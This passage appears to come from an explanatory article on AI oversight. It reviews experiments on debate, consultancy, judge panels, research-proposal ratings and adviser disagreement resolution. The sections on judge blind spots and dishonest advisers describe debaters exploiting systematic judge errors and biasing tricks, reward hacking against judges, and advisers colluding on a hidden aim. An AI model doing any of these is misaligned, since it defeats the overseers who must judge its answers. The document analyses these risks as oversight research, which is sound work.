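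Asking a model would also have been a much easier way to get the right answers. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, chose the true statement about 85 percent of the time before reading any debate. *Confirmation Bias* (2026) recommends testing whether a method of oversight outperforms deferring to the model, and on these questions the human judges did far worse than deferring would have. But the models had probably been trained on many of the facts, and deferring to a model offers no protection if the model is dishonest.

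Confidence gave some indication of who was right. When Carro and colleagues combined participants from several conditions, 61.3 percent were right after the debate. Among those at least 85 percent confident, 75 percent were right, but only about a quarter of participants were that confident.

In another condition, 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, to see whether the correction carried over. Their accuracy was 50.6 percent before and 58.4 percent after, which is too close to chance to show that it did. The statements may also contain errors, because the researchers wrote them and no experts in the ten fields checked them.

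### Beliefs about COVID-19

People may cling harder to beliefs they have argued about for years. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. The study compared 448 debates with 448 consultancies. In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question either copy.

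| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

The study's headline figures, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, are how far debate finished ahead of consultancy. Debate improved both groups by about seven points. About half of its lead among mainstream judges arose because consultancy made them worse, and its lead among sceptics was not statistically significant. When a lone adviser argued for a falsehood to judges who had started out right, about half of them gave up the right answer.

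The sceptics started at 62 percent, so they were right about most individual claims despite their general views. Carro's participants with wrong general beliefs started at 20 percent. Rahman and colleagues therefore mostly tested whether debate helps people with a bias, while Carro and colleagues tested whether it helps people who are mistaken about the question. Debate helped in both cases, perhaps because the debaters supplied facts that the judges lacked.

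Rahman and colleagues also measured whether judges' confidence matched their accuracy, using the *Brier score*, which is the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the probability a judge gives to their own answer being right, and o is 1 if it is right and 0 if it isn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy. Debate therefore left them only slightly better than someone who always admits to not knowing, and consultancy left them considerably worse.

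### AI judges did not gain as consistently

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges. The table shows the results for models that started with whatever they already knew.

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate | Significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | no |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | no |
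| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | no |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.40% | 62.80% | no |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.20% | 58.60% | no |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.30% | 47.50% | yes |

Most of the larger models had little room to improve. The small ones often went wrong because of the order of the debaters rather than their arguments. Llama chose the true statement 83.3 percent of the time when its defender came first in the transcript, and 42.4 percent when its defender came second.

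Carro and colleagues created mistaken AI judges by telling models to hold the false general belief. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5 to 20.2 percent but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7 to 5.6 percent. The researchers had told the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to abandon it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. The results may therefore reflect which instruction each model followed rather than how easily it can be persuaded.

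### What voting adds

The highest human scores came from panels that Carro and colleagues assembled afterwards. They grouped people who had separately judged the same debate into 72 trios and calculated how each trio would have voted. By simple majority, trios were right 43.1 percent of the time before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. With votes weighted by confidence, so that one judge at 90 could outvote two at 40, the figures were 45.8 and 65.3 percent.

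Part of this gain is arithmetic. If three judges are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

For p = 0.42 this is 38 percent, and for p = 0.58 it is 62 percent. So when each judge improves by 16 points, the majority improves by 24, because voting exaggerates whichever way the judges lean. If each board member is more likely than not to be wrong about the fallback, adding members makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

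After the debate, weighting by confidence made only two more of the 72 trios right. Even with weighting, trios in which most members had started with the wrong general belief were right only 44.4 percent of the time.

Some of the votes in these trios came from a condition in which participants gave their own verdicts and then discussed the debate in an online chat for three to ten minutes, in groups of two to four with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent during the discussion, while their average confidence rose by five points. If the hospital's board talks for another ten minutes after the critic and the project manager have finished, it may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

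In discussions among three AI judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with different assigned beliefs, a judge who was right but outnumbered gave up the right answer 25.8 percent of the time. An outnumbered judge who was wrong adopted the right answer 17.7 percent of the time. This difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and it reversed in panels that mixed models from several companies, where outnumbered judges gave up the right answer 18.7 percent of the time and adopted it 25.8 percent of the time.

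Requiring the copies to agree on an answer lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. However, Carro and colleagues counted a panel as wrong if it failed to agree, which happened in 4.1 percent of panels and could account for much of the drop.

### Steering towards a judge's blind spot

A judge who errs at random will sometimes favour an honest debater and sometimes a dishonest one, but a systematic error recurs whenever the same kind of claim comes up, so a debater can learn to exploit it. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that such errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that varied juries may reduce the risk.

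The danger is greatest when debaters can choose what the judge decides. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* deals with protocols that break a claim into smaller and smaller subclaims and have people judge only the last ones. A judge who gets 99 percent of these right will still get every debate wrong if a dishonest debater can always steer the argument to one of the others. Training may teach debaters to do this, since models already learn to fool the judges that reward them, as in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

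If three judges each err on one percent of claims, and their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong on only about 3 claims in 10,000. The debater then has far fewer claims to exploit, though a large enough argument may still contain one. If all three judges are wrong about the same claims, the jury is no safer than a single judge.

People seem to share some of these weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about who was guilty in detective stories. In some debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing meant to influence how judges read the rest. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least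 one AI judge, so a debater who used such tricks at random would probably gain less, though one trained to find the most effective tricks might gain more.

The panel data partly support the argument for varied juries. Going from three to seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 brought no reliable improvement, as expected if the copies make the same mistakes. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3 to 64.3 percent, but did not help panels of copies. The mixed panels also had different demographic roles, though, and their members adopted the false beliefs less readily, so variety may not explain the whole gain. Using different models also doesn't guarantee different errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three small models was right 89.61 percent of the time, compared with 89.55 percent for its best member alone, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

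Carro's debaters defended fixed statements and knew nothing about the judges' beliefs, so none of these panels faced a debater looking for its weaknesses. The experiment therefore measures how panels do on average, whereas Voudouris and colleagues worry about the worst claim a debater could find.

### When the dispute is about the future

Carro and colleagues used only questions with known answers. One pair of statements mentions 2030, but the true statement says only that the consultancy McKinsey *estimated* there would be 2,000 to 5,000 working quantum computers by then. A judge can get this right today whatever happens in 2030. Rahman and colleagues screened out claims whose truth depended heavily on the date. The research agenda in UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* likewise assumes that someone could in theory know the quality of an AI's output.

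On the Friday before the hospital's launch, nobody can tell which board members hold the right belief. If a debate raises a member's estimate of the chance that a return to the old system would fail from 20 to 50 percent, it could have corrected or deceived that member. The claim is also hypothetical, since it concerns what would happen if staff had to go back. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists limited reasoning about such cases as a separate weakness of human supervision, alongside biased judgement.

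Some of the dispute is still like the question about Concorde. A board member may wrongly believe that technicians have tested a full return, and the critic can produce the test log. The experiments give some reason to expect debate to correct such beliefs. They provide much less evidence about whether debate would improve the member's estimate of how well tired nurses will cope on Sunday night.

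The board would also need a different way to combine its members' views. Suppose three members put the chance of a failed return at 10, 10 and 45 percent. All three would vote that the return will probably work. Yet their average estimate is about 22 percent, and in the earlier example the hospital should have preferred its other launch plan once the chance reached 12 percent.

Weighting votes by confidence could make this worse. Someone who says 50 percent about a settled fact usually knows little, but the technician who knows the backups best may forecast 50 percent because the outcome is that uncertain. The technician's vote would then count for less than that of a confident but uninformed colleague. The board could instead average its members' probabilities and ask separately how much harm a failed return would do, since the judges at AI-Plans often disagreed more about whether a criticism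 mattered than about whether it was true.

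## When the two sides may change their minds

A critic assigned to one side can't tell the board that the project manager's arguments are convincing. Other procedures let two people who disagree about a plan discuss it, and either may concede. The management experiments give some reason to doubt this approach, because groups that talked until they agreed were more satisfied but made worse recommendations than groups with a devil's advocate. But those groups had to reach a joint decision, and a procedure can let people concede without requiring one.

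### Ten researchers and 135 research plans

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) wanted to test whether AI models can tell good AI safety research proposals from bad ones. They needed experts' judgements to compare with the models', and experts often disagree. So they had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions, and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety.

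Four researchers rated each set of three proposals. Working alone, they scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, but they did not have to agree. The schedule allowed about six minutes of solo work and four minutes of discussion per proposal.

Partners who have just talked naturally sound more alike. Baig and colleagues therefore compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not heard the conversation. A random guess about which of two proposals the others preferred would be right half the time.

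They report that agreement rose from 53 to 68 percent. However, the first figure covers all ratings before discussion, and the second covers only the strongly confident ratings after it. The full results separate the two changes:

| Ratings counted | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak confidence | 56% | 46% |
| Medium confidence | 49% | 42% |
| Strong confidence | 59% | 68% |
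| All | 53% | 49% |

After discussion alone, agreement fell from 53 to 49 percent. Keeping only the strong ratings, without discussion, raised it to 59 percent. Doing both raised it to 68 percent. Perhaps talking to a partner showed people which of their opinions they could defend, so the confidence they still had afterwards was better founded.

Baig and colleagues also checked whether discussion did more than pool two opinions. When they averaged a confident researcher's original score with the partner's, agreement was only 57 percent, so the discussion seems to have added something. But each figure for strong ratings is based on fewer than 80 comparisons, and one researcher supplied 30 of the 58 clear preferences behind the 68 percent, so the rise from 59 to 68 percent could be chance.

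### Misreadings and real disagreements

Baig and colleagues recorded the conversations and had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17 percent, one researcher had misread the proposal. In another 9 percent, one of them didn't know about relevant earlier research, and in 6 percent both found the text confusing.

A short conversation can clear up a misreading. Suppose a reviewer of the hospital's plan thinks that technicians will switch off the old system on Friday, when they will only stop staff from adding to it. The project manager can point to the paragraph that says so, and the reviewer can drop the objection. A critic required to argue to the end would have to keep defending it.

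The two largest groups of disagreements were harder to settle. In 23 percent of disagreements, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. In 21 percent, they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently. One researcher ranked a proposal first because it was a simple and necessary first step, while the partner thought it was unoriginal. After talking, they kept nearly the same rankings, though the first researcher now gave the two rival proposals equal scores. They did learn that they disagreed about what makes research worthwhile.

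### What the finished test measures

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart after discussion. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that the other researchers' scores favoured the proposal that the confident researcher preferred 77 percent of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose that proposal 60 percent of the time, and the other models did no better than chance.

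Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of roughly ten points, so the test can't rank the models precisely.

The comparison with people is also not quite even, because the researchers had talked to a partner and the models had not. Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models tended to favour the one that answered it more directly, although they were instructed not to focus on this.

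Selecting pairs with a large gap in scores also removed many close calls. That makes sense for a benchmark, which needs labels people can trust, but a board arguing over a contested flaw is probably facing a close call.

### Why agreement isn't accuracy

Nobody carried out the 135 proposals, so nobody knows which would have produced useful research. The 77 percent measures how often experts agree, and a little arithmetic shows how far that can be from how often they are right. Suppose one of two proposals really is better, and two researchers each pick it with probability p, independently of each other. They will agree with probability

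p² + (1 − p)²

If p is 0.8, the expected agreement rate is 0.68, the figure Baig and colleagues found for strong ratings after discussion. But the rate is also 0.68 if p is 0.2, so two terrible judges can agree as often as two good ones. Real judges also aren't independent. All ten researchers came through two organisations, a fellowship programme and a research centre, and may have picked up the same enthusiasms there.

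One way around this is to score judgement by its results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the outcomes, while a separate AI did the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing, a 2.3-fold advantage (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

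This doesn't contradict the results on TASTE, because Sherburn tested a newer model on a different skill. A researcher who can run an experiment and look at the outcome doesn't have to judge the whole plan in advance. But Sherburn's result does mean that a low score for agreement with experts isn't proof of poor research judgement. Sherburn could also score the work within days, whereas the hospital gets one weekend and never finds out how the other plan would have gone.

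### Grant panels that agreed only with themselves

Panels that award research grants discuss the plans they judge. For *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) recruited 42 people with experience reviewing for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and divided them into four panels. The panels drew on the same pool of 25 real applications for cancer research. Three members of a panel scored each of its applications from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The panel then discussed the better-scoring half and scored those applications again.

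To measure agreement, Pier and colleagues used *Krippendorff's alpha*:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected if the scores were assigned at random. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

| Agreement | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Within a panel | 0.090 | 0.665 |
| Between panels | 0.231 | −0.052 |

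Scores moved much closer together within panels, but not between them. One application, which the researchers called "Molloy", shows how this can happen. Its reviewers in two panels began with the same average score of 3. In the first panel, all three reviewers announced a 4 after the discussion. The chair remarked that this was a very good score for an application with such serious problems, and one after another they changed their scores to 5, a worse score. Nobody made such a remark in the second panel, where the reviewers' scores still averaged 3 at the end.

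It is less certain that discussion drove the panels apart. Only 12 applications were discussed in more than one panel. For these, the average gap between the most and least favourable panels grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points. This increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The panels also discussed only applications they already rated highly, and it is harder to agree on the order of several good plans than to tell good plans from bad ones. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* describes earlier estimates of reviewers' reliability between 0 and 0.5, several of them based on a narrow range of applications, such as the top 18 percent. An analysis of the full range found a reliability of about 0.6.

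Other studies partly match these findings. Pier and colleagues cite a Finnish experiment in which two panels reviewed the same 65 applications, and discussion didn't make the scores more reliable. *NIH peer review* found that scores from real panels varied less after discussion. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, by contrast, found that experts reviewing proposals for these EU grants already agreed closely before they met. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves only 10 to 13 percent of proposals across the funding line.

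Choosing reviewers more carefully may not reduce disagreement much. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, examined 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found mostly small links between disagreement and factors such as the reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to each other.

A second panel looks more promising. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes a randomised trial by Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council in which using two independent panels to score applications made funding decisions more reliable. The comparison between separate pairs in *TASTE* relies on the same idea. If the hospital's board talks until everyone accepts the fallback, their agreement mostly reflects that meeting. It would be stronger evidence for the fallback if a second group that never met the first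 also accepted it, though both groups may still have relied on the same faulty test.

### Looking for the crux

Jiang and colleagues built a procedure called *disagreement resolution*, in which two AI advisers try to resolve their disagreement before a weaker judge decides. It borrows from *double crux*, a technique for arguments between people that appeared on the forum LessWrong in 2016. The two people look for a shared crux, a point that would change the first person's mind if settled one way and the second's if settled the other.

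At the hospital, the project manager might give up on a Monday return if technicians can't copy the weekend's new entries back into the old system. But suppose the reviewer would doubt the return even if they could, because too few staff are working on Sunday night. Then copying is a crux only for the project manager, and a successful test wouldn't change the reviewer's mind. The pair would do better to find this out before they spend Saturday on the test.

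In disagreement resolution, each adviser first answers the question alone and explains why. If the answers differ, both then go through the same steps in every round:

1. Read the other adviser's last argument and name the disputed premise, step or sub-question behind the disagreement.
2. Reconsider how likely each answer is, and report high, medium or low confidence.
3. Keep the current answer or adopt the other adviser's.
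4. Write a new argument.

The advisers stop when they agree, or after five rounds. The judge then reads the whole exchange and gives an answer. These steps don't require the crux to be one for both sides. The advisers also have only the question and each other's arguments to go on, while people using double crux could leave the room and check.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on difficult multiple-choice questions in science and other expert subjects. They used two pairs of advisers (GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking) and two much weaker judges. They kept only the questions on which one adviser was right and the other wrong.

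| How the answer was chosen | Percent right |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6 |
| Judge after standard debate | 49.2 |
| Judge after two separate sets of advice | 57.0 |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1 |
| Always the stronger adviser's first answer | 64.6 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points, but debate was a weak baseline here. Judges did better than with debate when they read two advisers who never responded to each other. They would have done better still by ignoring the discussion and trusting the stronger adviser, if they had known which one that was.

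To address this last problem, Jiang and colleagues ran a second test, dropping some questions so that each adviser started out right about half the time and neither was the stronger one to trust. Averaged over the twelve combinations of advisers, judges and question sets, accuracy was then about 59 percent with disagreement resolution and 42 percent with debate. So the discussions tended to move towards the truth.

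The advantage of disagreement resolution over debate also depended on which models argued and which judged. It was 21.3 points for GLM and Kimi but only 4.3 for GPT-4o and Claude. When Jiang and colleagues compared judges of different ability for the GPT-4o and Claude pair, disagreement resolution helped the weakest judges most, while the stronger judges did about three points better with debate.

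### When both advisers end up wrong

A weak judge does well here because it has very little left to judge. Jiang and colleagues express its accuracy roughly as

P(both advisers end up right) + q × P(they still disagree)

where q is the judge's chance of picking the right answer from two. GPT-4o and Claude still disagreed at the end of only 2 of their 367 discussions, so q hardly mattered. Across both pairs of advisers, the judge GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607.

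In the agreement trap, both advisers settle on the same wrong answer. One adviser was right at the start of every discussion, but after GPT-4o and Claude talked, GPT-4o-mini was right only about 59 percent of the time. Since it almost always followed them, they must have agreed on a wrong answer in roughly 40 percent of cases. Each time, the transcript contained the right answer and an argument for it, but the adviser defending it had given it up.

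Discussion made the advisers worse on the hardest questions, which came from a test called Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-4o-mini was right 58.0 percent of the time when it read separate advice from GPT-4o and Claude, but 38.6 percent of the time after the two had tried to resolve their disagreement. GPT-4o was especially easy to sway and changed its answer in 86 percent of its turns, in both directions.

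Jiang and colleagues attribute the successes to advisers whose confidence matched their accuracy, and prove that such advisers will usually end up agreeing on the truth. But the advisers' reported confidence doesn't look that well matched. To calculate Brier scores, Jiang and colleagues treated "high" confidence as a probability of 0.75, so an adviser that always reported "high" would score 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. GLM-4.6 scored about 0.07 and 0.54. It reported nearly as much confidence in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so neither its partner nor the judge could have learned much from its reported confidence.

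At the hospital, the technician might be right about the backups and still give in after ten minutes with a confident project manager. If the board hears only that the two now agree, it will be worse off than if it had read two separate memos. It should ask what changed the technician's mind, because a new test result is a good reason to change it and the project manager's confidence is not.

### Advisers who may not be honest

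All of this assumes that the advisers are trying to find the right answer. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this. They assume that the models generally follow their instructions and reason reliably, and argue that a fundamentally dishonest model would be a similar problem for debate.

People who favour debate have reason to disagree with that last point. Oversight is supposed to work even when nobody knows whether a system is honest, so a method that assumes honesty takes for granted much of what the overseer wanted to find out. Irving and colleagues made debate zero-sum for this reason, so that a debater gains by exposing the other's false statement whether or not it cares about the truth. In disagreement resolution, a dishonest adviser only has to persuade its partner, or not even that if the two share a hidden aim, and the judge will then almost certainly go along.

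Suppose the company that sold the hospital its new system sends a consultant to settle the dispute about the fallback. The consultant falsely tells the technician that another hospital completed the same return in six hours. If the technician believes it, the board sees two experts who agree. A critic assigned to oppose the launch would have had a reason to ask for the other hospital's name.

Debate still depends on assumptions. Its supporters have to show that training makes debaters look for each other's errors, that the critic can find them, and that the judge will recognise them. The obfuscated arguments and bluffing critics described earlier are cases where these assumptions fail. But researchers can test them without first knowing that the models are honest.

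Jiang and colleagues did not include a deliberately dishonest adviser or train models with their procedure. Training could make matters worse. If a developer rewarded two advisers whenever a weak judge accepted their shared answer, the advisers could earn the reward by agreeing on anything the judge found plausible. The judge in these experiments accepted nearly everything the advisers agreed on.
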